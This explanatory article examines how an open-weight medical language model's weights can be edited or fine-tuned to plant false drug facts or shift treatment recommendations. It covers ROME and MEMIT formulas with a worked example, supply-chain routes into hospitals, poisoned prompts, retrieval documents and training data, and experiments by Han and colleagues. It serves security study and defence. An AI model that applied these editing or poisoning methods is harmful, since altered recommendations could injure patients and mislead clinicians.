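# Editing a medical AI model's weights to change which treatments it recommends

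## What is altered, and who could alter it

Suppose a doctor asks a language model running on the hospital's own server which drug to give first for hypertension (high blood pressure). The model names beta-blockers, a class of drugs that slow the heart, as the sole first choice, which none of the main European or American guidelines recommends. It gives this answer because someone changed its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. It still answers nearly every other question as it did before. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, used the beta-blocker example to illustrate how a drug company might profit from a manipulated model. The example is hypothetical, but in the same paper they planted false biomedical facts in language models by changing about 1% of the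 weights.

Computer scientists developed weight editing (also called knowledge editing or model editing) to update outdated facts in a large model without the expense of retraining it. The aim is to change selected weights so that one association changes and the rest stay the same. In medicine, the target is a medical association, a link the model has learned between two medical concepts, such as insulin and high blood sugar. The same methods can replace a true association with a false one, and so can ordinary further training on biased examples.

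### Weights, MLP layers and adapters

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into short pieces called tokens and represents each one as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which carries information from one token to another, and an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on one token's vector at a time. The MLP layer consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. In the form that Han and colleagues describe, and leaving out minor terms, it computes

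MLP(x) = W_proj · GELU(W_fc · x)

where x is the incoming vector and GELU is a function that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. The block adds the result to the vector and hands the sum to the next block. After the last block the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Researchers often describe MLP layers as the place where a transformer stores facts. In this view, W_fc and GELU produce a pattern of activity, the "key", that is characteristic of a subject such as insulin, and W_proj converts the key into a "value" that makes words about high blood sugar more probable. Altering W_proj can make the same key produce a different value. Han and colleagues altered only this matrix, in a single block, with a rank-one edit, which adds to the matrix the product of one column vector and one row vector.

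Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, is the more familiar way to change weights. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. A variant that needs less computation freezes the original weight matrix W and trains a LoRA adapter, a pair of small matrices A and B. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter with an inner dimension of 8 holds about 65,000. The adapter's publisher can distribute it as a separate file or permanently add BA to W. An attacker misuses fine-tuning by supplying poisoned samples, which are training examples with deliberately wrong or biased answers.

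In *Position*, a paper arguing that editing poses serious safety risks, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimate that LoRA needs hundreds of examples or more and adds about 1% to the number of weights. ROME, a widely used rank-one method, needs one example and adds no weights, so the edited model is the same size and speed as the original.

### A false fact and a shifted preference

Some alterations make a model state a plain falsehood. The highest recommended dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) is 4,000 mg a day, and Han and colleagues point out that a patient who took twice as much on a manipulated model's advice would risk liver damage. In another of their examples, a model calls aspirin safe for all children. Aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, which is rare but can be fatal, in a child who has had flu or chickenpox. Anyone with a drug reference can show that these statements are wrong.

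A shifted preference is much harder to call an error, because many conditions have several defensible treatments and the alteration only makes the model pick one of them more often. Pastore, Bellagamba and colleagues (2025), in *How the Latest Guidelines Are Changing the Diagnostic and Therapeutic Landscape*, list four first-line drug classes for hypertension: ACE inhibitors, angiotensin receptor blockers, dihydropyridine calcium channel blockers, and thiazide or thiazide-like diuretics. Suppose an unaltered model recommends one of these to 30 of every 100 patients for whom it is a reasonable option, and the altered model recommends it to 60. A reviewer who checked any one of those 60 patients' files would find the recommendation reasonable. The alteration shows only in the rate, so recognising it requires knowing the earlier rate or the rate a trustworthy copy of the model would give.

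Beta-blockers fall between these cases because the guidelines disagree. The European Society of Cardiology took them off its first-line list in 2024 and reserves them for patients with a specific reason to take one, such as angina or heart failure. The American guidelines of 2025 also keep them as secondary drugs. *European Hypertension Guidelines* (Zeniodi, Tsaganos and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Society of Hypertension still presents them as first-line agents. So calling beta-blockers "the sole first choice" is false under all of these guidelines, but a European doctor could defend calling them "a first-line option".

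A model that moderately favoured beta-blockers for hypertension would be recommending what many doctors already prescribe. Derington, Berchie and colleagues (2025), in *First-Line β-Blocker Use for Hypertension in the Veterans Health Administration*, studied 774,821 US veterans who started a beta-blocker for hypertension between 2000 and 2022, and found that 88% had no compelling indication for one. The figure was still 82% in the last five years of the period, although American guidelines had advised against the practice since 2014.

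The same difference appears among the attacks that Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*. They tried to make models discourage vaccination, recommend harmful drug combinations and order unnecessary scans. Before any tampering, OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended a harmful combination for 1% of their patient notes but a CT scan for 64%, so one more CT recommendation does not stand out.

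### From the public hub to the hospital

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, change and redistribute. Hospitals want such models mainly for privacy, since using a commercial model in the cloud means sending patient data outside the hospital. University Hospital Bonn runs the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 on its own server. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes the service as permanent and open to more than 10,000 employees. In Japan, Hokkaido University Hospital has run Kimi K2.6 inside its closed network since 14 September 2026, and *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to connect it to patient records. Neither hospital lets a model prescribe, and Bonn approved its system only for radiology text support,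 without autonomous clinical decisions. But one of the ten ready-made prompts in Bonn's pilot asked for guideline recommendations, and radiologists rated it among the most useful, so the doctor's question about hypertension is not far from current use.

First, the developer trains the model and uploads the weights to a public hub. Youssef and colleagues think an outsider is unlikely to fool an organisation with that much expertise, but that one of its own employees might.

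Very many people could plant edits in a model distributed through Hugging Face, the central repository for open models. It holds more than 200,000 text-generation models, in addition to other kinds, according to *Beyond the Binary*, a report on open-weight AI from the think tank Centre for Future Generations. Anyone can take one of them, change it and publish the result with a claim of better performance. Youssef and colleagues point out that nobody verifies whether the new weights come from the training the publisher describes, and that the altered model may have a name close to the original's. They imagine a model that summarises news better, as advertised, but also contains planted edits. The medical equivalent would be a model that was trained on clinical text as claimed but also had one association changed. Making the edits takes little skill or money, because free software libraries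 perform them, and one published method changed ten facts in a seven-billion-weight Llama model in under three minutes.

A hospital that wants only the developer's model still has to be careful about which file it takes. Large models often circulate as quantised copies, in which someone has rounded the weights to fewer bits to save memory. Bonn ran DeepSeek-R1 in this form to fit it on eight graphics processors. Rounding changes almost every number in the file, so a simple comparison with the original doesn't show whether anything else has changed.

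Choosing a model by its exam results does not rule out an altered model either. Hokkaido compared three candidates partly by their scores on Japanese medical benchmarks, and Kimi K2.6 earned 480 of 500 points on the 2026 national licensing examination. That examination has 400 questions, and one altered association would affect few of them, perhaps none.

The next stage is local fine-tuning. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small model on a single consumer graphics card to extract information from radiology reports, so a department, or even one person in it, can do this step. An alteration can enter through the training examples, a downloaded adapter, or a direct edit of the finished weights. The paper lists as an advantage that the hospital then freezes the model and keeps it under version control. Freezing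 prevents later silent changes, but it also preserves anything already wrong with the model.

Han and colleagues write that groups often re-upload their fine-tuned models for others to use, so one alteration can reach hospitals that never dealt with the person who made it. They argue that an edit to a base model carries over to the chat models that others fine-tune from it. Youssef and colleagues cite a supporting result on backdoors, which are altered behaviours that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Backdoors produced by one editing method survived later fine-tuning.

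Anyone who can overwrite the weight file or load an adapter on the hospital's own server can change the model. Nowak and colleagues list supply-chain compromise as a risk of local hosting, but the firewalls, network zones and monitoring they built mainly stop patient data from leaving. Such controls don't protect against weights that were altered before they arrived.

The laboratory results may not carry over to these two hospitals because the models differ in structure. Han and colleagues edited models such as GPT-J and the eight-billion-weight Llama-3, which have one MLP layer per block. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-R1 are mixture-of-experts models, in which a block holds many alternative MLP layers and uses only a few for each token. Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion weights and uses 32 billion at a time. Editing one matrix may not have as much effect in such models. This concern applies less to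 fine-tuning, which does not depend on finding one particular matrix.

### Commercial models, and motives

Someone who publishes models on a hub cannot alter a commercial model whose weights never leave the vendor, but the vendor's employees still have access to the weights, and some vendors let customers fine-tune a private version. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 and GPT-4o on poisoned samples, and both models shifted towards the harmful recommendations. A customer who does this never sees the weights and does not affect the version that other customers use. The danger arises when the customer is a company that sells its private version to clinics as a medical assistant, or when it bought its training data from someone with an interest in what the model recommends.

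Commercial promotion is the most obvious motive. Han and colleagues suggest that a pharmaceutical company might alter a model to promote its drug, though they don't claim that any company has done so. The scale makes this plausible, since about a third of adults aged 30 to 79 have hypertension and a single altered model answers many questions. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026), a paper on running models inside organisations, uses the example of a mid-sized hospital whose server handles roughly 648,000 requests a day. An opponent of vaccination might instead want a model that discourages it, and a seller of imaging services might want one that recommends more scans. Someone who wants to damage a developer's reputation could plant conspicuous errors in a copy of its model. A company promoting a drug would have more reason to shift a preference than to plant a falsehood, because an answer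 that harms patients or contradicts every guideline invites an investigation.

Discovering an error may not expose the attacker. Youssef and colleagues expect users to blame a suspicious answer on the ordinary unreliability of language models. That would have been a reasonable guess in Bonn, where radiologists reported at least one clinically serious error in four of the ten tasks they tried, and nothing suggested tampering.

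### Other ways to produce the same answer

Changing the weights is only one way to make a model recommend beta-blockers. The alternatives require control over different things, and their effects last for different lengths of time.

| Method | What the attacker must control | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Changed weights | The weight file, an adapter or the fine-tuning examples | As long as anyone uses that copy, and possibly in models derived from it |
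| Hidden instruction in the prompt | The text that the software places before the user's question | Until someone removes the instruction |
| Tampered retrieval document | A document in the collection that the model searches | Until someone corrects the document |
| Poisoned pre-training data | Text that the developer collects before training | From the first release onwards, in every copy, until the developer corrects or retrains the model |

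A hidden instruction can change a model's recommendations as much as altered weights can. Yang and colleagues tried both on the same tasks. GPT-4o recommended vaccination for 88% of patient notes at baseline, 6% under a malicious prompt and 20% after poisoned fine-tuning. The doctor may never see such an instruction. In Hokkaido, for instance, the server, not the user, sets each model's instructions. But the instruction is readable text, so an administrator who looks can find and delete it.

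In retrieval, the model looks up documents and answers from them. On 180 questions about Hokkaido's hospital documents, Kimi K2.6 answered 11% correctly without the documents and 97% when it could search and read them, which suggests that whoever edits a document largely decides the answers that depend on it. The system cites the document's location, so a doctor can open it and check. However, retrieval does not correct altered weights. Han and colleagues warn that a manipulated model could still direct users to incorrect information, and that a doctor short of time may miss a subtle difference between guidelines.

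Poisoning the pre-training data requires no access to the model. Han and colleagues cite work by Carlini and colleagues showing that such attacks are practical on the web-scale datasets developers train on. But the attacker has to act before training and cannot be sure what the model will learn from the planted text. Someone who edits a trained model's weights can test the result and try again before publishing the model.

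Correcting an altered open-weight model at the source does not repair copies that have already been downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes the general point that nobody can recall an open-weight release. Doctors at a hospital that downloaded the altered model will keep getting the altered answer until someone there replaces the file.

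## How a rank-one edit changes one association

Han and colleagues took their method from ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rests on a theory of how a language model recalls facts. The theory explains much of what such an edit does, including why it still works when a question is reworded and why it sometimes also changes answers about similar subjects. One part of the theory, the idea that researchers should edit a fact in the layer where the model stores it, has held up poorly.

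### The MLP layer as a memory

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2020) proposed that an MLP (feed-forward) layer works like a lookup table. Each row of W_fc is a detector that responds more strongly to some inputs than to others. Each detector has a matching column in W_proj, and the layer's output is the sum of these columns, each weighted by how strongly its detector responds.

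They tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They chose 160 of its 65,536 detectors at random and collected the 25 passages that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one pattern in the passages for every detector. One detector responded to passages about television shows, another to text ending in a range of times. The columns were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the next word a column promoted most matched the word that followed its detector's strongest passage up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but well above the 0.0004% expected by chance. In the lower ten layers, the match rate was close to zero.

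A fact also seems to be spread across many detectors. A typical passage activated hundreds of them in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every one of its columns.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ROME, defines a key k as the full list of responses to one token inside an MLP layer. The key's value is v = W_proj k. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, a key has 16,384 numbers and a value has 4,096. One matrix can hold many such pairs, provided that multiplying each key by the matrix gives something close to the right value. Researchers were already describing matrices as memories of this kind in 1972. The view of MLP layers as key-value memories is still current, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents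 the layer as a possible "knowledge retrieval module".

### Tracing a fact through the model

Meng and colleagues describe a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, its location, and Seattle. They used causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 blocks, retrieves the object. They first ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved all its internal vectors. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens to obscure the subject. Finally, they repeated the noisy run many times, restoring one saved vector each time, and checked whether this made the right answer more probable.

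Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the average probability of the right word from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one vector in a middle block, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back an average of 8.7 percentage points. At the same token, restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLP layers in the middle blocks add information about the subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention layers later carry that information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

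### The three steps of an edit

One of Han and colleagues' test prompts is "Insulin is a common medication that treats". The correct completion is "hyperglycemia" (high blood sugar), and the false one is "hypoglycemia" (low blood sugar), which insulin can cause.

The editor first finds the key for insulin by running the model on several short random texts that end in "insulin", recording the detectors' responses at the name's last token, and averaging them. Averaging makes the key depend less on the words before the name. Without the random text before the name, ROME's overall score on Meng and colleagues' tests dropped from 89.2 to 86.1.

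The editor next searches for the new value, v_adv, while keeping every weight fixed. This is a vector that would make the model output "hypoglycemia" if the MLP layer produced it at that token. Meng and colleagues search by gradient descent, adjusting the vector in at most 20 small steps. They add a penalty for changing how the model continues "Insulin is a", so that the model still represents insulin as the same kind of thing. The penalty matters because a transformer processes text from left to right. Its computation at the word "insulin" cannot depend on the words that follow, so the new value is used whether the question concerns what insulin treats, how to store it or what it costs.

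The last step changes the matrix so that k leads to v_adv:

W′ = W + (v_adv − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- W is the layer's W_proj matrix before the edit, and W′ is the same matrix afterwards.
- k is the subject's key, written as a column of numbers.
- v_adv is the value that produces the false answer. Wk is the value that the unedited matrix gives for the same key, so v_adv − Wk is the shift that the edit has to produce.
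- C is a square matrix that summarises the keys already in use, and C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- The sign ᵀ turns a column into a row. The denominator is a single number, which scales the update so that W′k equals v_adv exactly.

The editor uses gradient descent only to find v_adv, then computes the new matrix directly from k and v_adv with the formula. Han and colleagues write at one point that gradient descent makes the adjustment, which is true only of the first step. On GPT-2 XL, the entire edit took Meng and colleagues about two seconds.

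### What C does

Many matrices would map k to v_adv, but most of them would ruin other associations. Suppose the columns of K are all the keys the layer already uses and the columns of V are their values. ROME assumes that the trained W minimizes the total squared error on these pairs. It then finds the matrix W′ that minimizes the same error subject to W′k = v_adv. The standard method for such problems gives (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, where C = KKᵀ and Λ is an unknown column vector. Multiplying on the right by C⁻¹ gives W′ − W = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, and the requirement that W′k = v_adv then determines Λ.

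Nobody outside the developer has the keys from training, and collecting them would be impractical even for the developer. Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 keys obtained by running the model on Wikipedia articles. The estimate only has to be right up to a constant factor, because C⁻¹ appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

Han and colleagues print the same formula but define C as kkᵀ, using only the key they want to edit. A matrix built from one key has no inverse, so the formula cannot be evaluated, and nobody could reproduce the edits from the printed equations alone. For k = (1, 0), for example, kkᵀ is [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. Multiplying a vector by this matrix sets its second coordinate to zero, and no other matrix can recover the lost value. In GPT-J, C has 16,384 rows and columns, so it takes at least 16,384 linearly independent keys to make it invertible. *Medical Foundation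 Models Are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, gives the same definition of C. The definition is most likely an error in the write-up, since both versions credit the formula to Meng and colleagues and the reported edits worked.

### A worked example

An example with two-number keys shows how the formula behaves. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Let k = (1, 0), v_adv = (0, 1) and C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], where each inner bracket is a row.

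The required shift is v_adv − Wk = (−1, 1). The inverse of C is [[2/3, −1/3], [−1/3, 2/3]], so C⁻¹k = (2/3, −1/3), and the denominator (C⁻¹k)ᵀk is 2/3. Dividing gives the row (1, −0.5). The update is the column (−1, 1) times this row, which is [[−1, 0.5], [1, −0.5]]. Adding it to W gives

W′ = [[0, 0.5], [1, 0.5]]

For any other key, the row (1, −0.5) determines how much of the shift that key receives: its first number minus half its second.

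| Key | Output before | Output after | Share of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100% |
| (0.9, 0.1), a near-paraphrase | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.05, 0.95) | 85% |
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 0% |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | −50% |

The second row of the table explains why edits generalise. If a doctor writes "my patient takes insulin" and the editor used different words before "insulin", the key at "insulin" differs slightly but still receives most of the shift. An edit to "acetaminophen" will likewise affect answers about its synonym "paracetamol" to the extent that the model gives the two names similar keys in that layer.

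The key (1, 2) illustrates locality. Its output does not change, even though it overlaps with the edited key, because the two parts of the row cancel. A real key has thousands of numbers, so there are many more directions in which the edit leaves a key's output unchanged.

The edit also moves the output for the key (0, 1) by (0.5, −0.5), even though that key is orthogonal to the edited one. This side effect comes from C. The stored keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) produce the matrix C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. An edit that ignored C would leave the output for (0, 1) unchanged but apply the full shift to the output for (1, 1). ROME's formula applies −50% of the shift to (0, 1) and +50% to (1, 1), which halves the total squared disturbance to the two. The method protects existing associations on average by accepting small errors in many of them.

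The edit shifts the value for every key by some multiple of the same vector. An edit that turns "high blood sugar" into "low blood sugar" can therefore push the value for a related drug towards the new answer or away from it. Whether the model's output for that drug changes depends on how close the model already was to giving a different answer.

### What "1.1% of the weights" means

Han and colleagues report that they manipulated 1.1% of the model's weights but do not say how they calculated the figure. It matches the size of one matrix in GPT-J, W_proj, which turns 16,384 numbers into 4,096 and so contains 16,384 × 4,096 ≈ 67.1 million weights. That is 1.1% of the model's total of about 6.05 billion.

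Geva and colleagues count 4d² weights in a typical block's attention layer and 8d² in its MLP layer, where d is the length of the vectors that pass between blocks. One of the two MLP matrices therefore holds a third of a block's weights. GPT-J has 28 blocks, so the edited matrix holds 1/84, or 1.2%, of the weights in all the blocks. Including the tables that convert tokens into vectors and back lowers its share to 1.1% of the whole model. In a model of the same design with 80 blocks, the share would be about 0.4%, but the edit would be just as effective if it used the right value.

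The edit overwrites 1.1% of the model's weights, but that figure overstates how much information the edit adds. The update is the product of a column of 4,096 numbers and a row of 16,384, so 20,480 numbers define all 67.1 million changes. That is 0.03% as many numbers as the matrix contains and about three millionths as many as the model contains. They would fit in a file of about 40 kilobytes, while GPT-J takes up 12 gigabytes at the same precision. The subject's key and C determine the row, so the false content enters only through the 4,096 numbers of v_adv.

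A ROME edit has the same form as a rank-one LoRA adapter attached to a single matrix, but the two methods compute the weight change differently.

### Spreading the change over several layers

ROME changes one fact at a time. The same group's follow-up, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, presents MEMIT, which can write thousands of facts at once. In GPT-J it alters the W_proj matrix in six consecutive layers, numbers 3 to 8. It first finds the vector that the last of these layers should pass on for each subject, then works upwards from layer 3. Each layer contributes an equal part of the change still needed, and MEMIT recomputes the keys after each layer because the earlier changes affect them. The update for one layer is

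Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K₁ are the keys of all the new facts, the columns of R are the shifts they need, and C₀ is the summary of existing keys multiplied by a constant that says how much the old associations should count.

According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference between the two methods is that ROME requires the new key to produce exactly the new value, while MEMIT fits the new pair approximately, along with all the existing pairs. With the numbers from the worked example and C₀ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], a single MEMIT update would move the output for the key (1, 0) only 40% of the way to the new value (0, 1), but it would also cut the side effect on the key (0, 1) from 50% to 20%. In a real model, updates to later layers make up most of the shortfall left by earlier ones.

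MEMIT's compromise helps when there are many facts to edit. Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 false statements into GPT-J. After MEMIT, the model gave the false object a higher probability than the true one for 98.9% of them, compared with 50.2% after 10,000 successive ROME edits. ROME's performance had begun to decline at 32 edits. With only a few edits, ROME worked better on reworded prompts, which Meng and colleagues attributed to its exact constraint. Someone who wants to change one drug recommendation therefore has little reason to use MEMIT.

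MEMIT also overwrites more of the model. The six matrices it edits make up about 6.7% of GPT-J. Youssef and colleagues list at most 3.4% for MEMIT, which is too low for GPT-J but would fit a model whose matrices are smaller relative to its total size.

### How fine-tuning differs

Fine-tuning can target the same matrix. For comparison, Meng and colleagues trained W_proj in one layer of GPT-J on a single false statement until the model produced it. They also tried a version that kept every weight within a tiny distance of its original value. The false statements came from CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 that they built for this purpose. Each statement comes with reworded prompts and with prompts about similar subjects, whose original answers are correct and should not change.

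| GPT-J, 2,000 statements | False answer rated above true one | The same, after rewording | True answer still ahead for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Plain fine-tuning taught the model the false answer but also made it give that answer for nearly every similar subject. Constraining the fine-tuning prevented this, but the model then often went back to the true answer when the wording changed. ROME avoided both problems, though its score on similar subjects fell by about four percentage points.

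The algebra suggests why a gradient step on the insulin prompt also affects sentences about other drugs. The step adds a separate product of a column and a row for every token in the prompt, and some of these tokens, such as "medication" and "treats", also occur in those sentences. The step also has no counterpart to C, so it does not account for the other keys.

This comparison favors ROME, because nobody who fine-tunes seriously uses a single statement. A person with several hundred varied examples can include correct answers about other drugs to keep those answers from changing. Fine-tuning can also teach a tendency, whereas ROME needs a definite subject and object and pushes the new answer towards certainty. In these tests, the false object ended up 99.4 percentage points more probable than the true one, on average. ROME therefore suits an attacker who wants to plant a falsehood such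 as a wrong maximum dose, but not one who wants a drug recommended to 60 patients in 100 instead of 30. None of these experiments attempted that kind of partial shift.

### Does the edit go where the fact is?

The original argument for ROME was that causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact and the edit then replaces it there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the place where tracing locates an individual fact matches the place where editing it works. The study traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Editing methods usually change GPT-J in layers 4 to 9, but tracing located many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

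The edits still worked at layer 6, ROME's default, where they achieved on average 99% of the largest possible increase in the false answer's probability. At every other layer that Hase and colleagues tried, except the last, the figure was above 96%. The correlation between tracing a fact to layer 6 and editing it successfully there was slightly negative, at −0.13, though it should have been positive if location mattered. Across all layers, the choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

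Hase and colleagues got the same result when they measured success on reworded prompts and on similar subjects, and also with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning. This suggests that the result didn't arise merely because nearly every edit succeeded, leaving little variation to explain. They then redefined the task to bring it closer to tracing, for instance by erasing a fact or strengthening it. In the most favourable version, tracing explained about 3% more of the variation. The evidence covers only two models of at most six billion weights and short English statements of simple facts, not clinical reasoning.

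The two groups' findings are compatible if one separates averages from individual cases. Averaged over many facts, Meng and colleagues' edits generalised best at the middle layers and at the last token of the subject's name, the same location that tracing had identified. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped to discover the importance of that token, but an editor cannot use it to choose the layer for a particular fact. They suggest that, because each block adds its output to a running total, a strong addition in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They call this a puzzling hypothesis, since later layers normally depend on the right input from earlier ones.

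A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model stored the original fact. The formula guarantees that the edited matrix maps k to v_adv, whether or not the matrix had anything to do with insulin before the edit. The formula can also be applied to models other than transformers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to several matrices in Mamba, a language model with a different architecture.

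This is mostly bad for the security of medical models. An attacker can skip the tracing and edit the layer that a free editing library selects by default, as *CounterMoral* (2026) did for legitimate research. A hospital that suspects a false claim about one drug would have to search every layer, not just those where tracing locates information about that drug. But the edit's simple column-times-row form may help identify the altered layer, according to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025).

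### What happens to related facts

An edit works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues found that GPT stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. In the hypertension example, an edit with "beta-blockers" as its subject might make the model say that beta-blockers are the sole first choice for high blood pressure. But a doctor is more likely to ask which drug to give for hypertension, and the altered value would not appear because that prompt doesn't mention beta-blockers. To change that answer, the attacker would have to edit "hypertension" instead, and the new value would then be present in every question about hypertension.

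Within one direction, an edit affects related facts unevenly. After Meng and colleagues moved Liberty Island to Scotland in GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond, combining the new location with an association it had already learned. After they changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine, though neither claim was part of the edit. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will generate plausible new claims with no basis in evidence. In a medical model, a false indication could come with invented doses or contraindications that the attacker would not control.

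Sometimes the model contradicts the edit. After GPT-J was edited to say that the musician Garth Knox was a native of Frankfurt, it wrote that his parents came from Frankfurt but that he was born and raised in Hanover. In another case, GPT-2 XL misdescribed the subject. After it was edited to say that Microsoft had developed the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, it wrote that Microsoft had used *Sonic Drift 2* for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. These examples were chosen to illustrate behaviour, so they do not show how common each failure is. Han and colleagues measured how far edits carry over to related questions for about a thousand medical facts.

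An attacker could try to repair such gaps with further edits, one for each direction and each related question, but each edit adds its own side effects. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports what happened when GPT-J was repeatedly edited with facts from CounterFact. With both ROME and MEMIT, answers about similar subjects steadily deteriorated as edits accumulated. The model also lost some of the earlier edits, almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT. Making a falsehood consistent across related questions is therefore likely to damage the model's other answers more than a single edit would, leaving more errors for an ordinary test to detect.

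## Experiments that edit single medical facts in language models

Researchers can reliably change how a language model completes a single medical sentence, but they have found it much harder to make the false fact influence the model's answers about patients. The main medical study, by Han and colleagues, reported very high success but relied mostly on sentence completions. In two later studies that asked longer questions, the edited fact often failed to carry over, and many unrelated answers changed.

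### A thousand false facts

Han and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 1,025 test facts on 928 biomedical topics. Each is an unfinished sentence with a true ending and a false one. The false ending is either the opposite of the truth or irrelevant to it. The set also contains rewordings of each sentence, portability prompts that test whether the false fact influences related content, and locality prompts on other matters, where the answers should stay the same. In total, there are 5,125 prompts, five per fact.

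The researchers edited four models: GPT-J (six billion weights, released in 2021), Llama-2 (seven billion, 2023), Llama-3 (eight billion, 2024) and Meditron, a version of Llama-2 trained further on medical text.

Their 2023 preprint, which used an earlier set of 1,038 facts written by GPT-3.5, includes a sample entry for the sentence "Ramipril is used to treat". Ramipril lowers blood pressure, so the true ending is "hypertension" and the false one is "hypotension" (low blood pressure). The entry also has three rewordings, such as "The main indication for Ramipril is", and five prompts meant to cover other aspects of the drug, including how it acts and its adverse effects, though two of the five are really further rewordings. All nine prompts name ramipril, so they cannot show whether the model would suggest it for a patient whose blood pressure is too low.

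A doctor with 12 years' experience checked 50 entries and judged 47 consistent with the intended false statement, two almost consistent and one inconsistent. With a sample this small, as many as one entry in six across the full set could have a problem. The preprint by Han and colleagues reports the same check with the same three numbers for the earlier set, so the 2024 paper may have reused the result for facts the doctor never saw.

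### What counts as success

The 2024 study defines attack success rate as the share of tokens in the false ending that the edited model predicts correctly. A model that predicts three of four tokens correctly therefore scores 75%. "Hypoglycemia" and "hyperglycemia" may share tokens, in which case even an unedited model would score above zero.

The preprint asks only whether the false ending is more probable than the true one. It gives these results for GPT-J:

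| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| False ending more probable than the true one | 2.4% | 99.7% |
| The same, after rewording | 3.9% | 95.0% |
| Free text closer to the false statement than the unedited model's text was | – | 79.8% |

Han and colleagues got similar results with three sizes of GPT-2, an older model. Even the smallest of the three, with 345 million weights, reached 99.3% on the original sentences and 90.1% on the rewordings.

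A score of 99.7% means that the model gave the false ending a higher probability than the true one in 99.7% of tests, but it may state the falsehood less often than that. If the model gave the false ending "hypotension" a probability of 10%, the true ending "hypertension" 5% and some third word 30%, the test would count as a success, although the model would most likely write the third word. However, Han and colleagues also found in the 2024 study that the average probability of the false ending rose greatly and that of the true ending fell, both for the original sentences and for the rewordings.

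The 79.8% figure warrants more caution. A separate language model trained on biomedical text converts each completion into a vector, and the edited model's completion counts if its vector is closer to the false statement's vector than the unedited model's is. The baseline is about 50%, the score expected from an edit that changed the wording at random. The measure can also count a completion that says ramipril does not treat hypotension. The 2024 paper reports a p-value below 10⁻²⁴⁰ for the rise in similarity, which rules out chance, but with so many completions even a modest rise could produce a very small p-value.

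### What the edited models wrote

Nitroprusside lowers blood pressure by relaxing blood vessels. After Han and colleagues edited GPT-J to associate nitroprusside with hyperglycemia (high blood sugar), the model presented the drug as a treatment for that condition in several contexts. The researchers conclude that the model can reason about the false fact and produce coherent but incorrect answers.

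The longer samples in the preprint don't support the word "coherent". In one, the edited model wrote that ramipril had shown efficacy against hypotension. Asked how ramipril acts, it described drugs that constrict blood vessels as the first treatment for low blood pressure, which is reasonable. It then called drugs that widen blood vessels the standard of care in shock, although they would lower blood pressure further. In another sample, the model wrote that insulin's main use is to prevent hypoglycemia, then correctly described hypoglycemia as too little glucose in the blood, usually treated with food.

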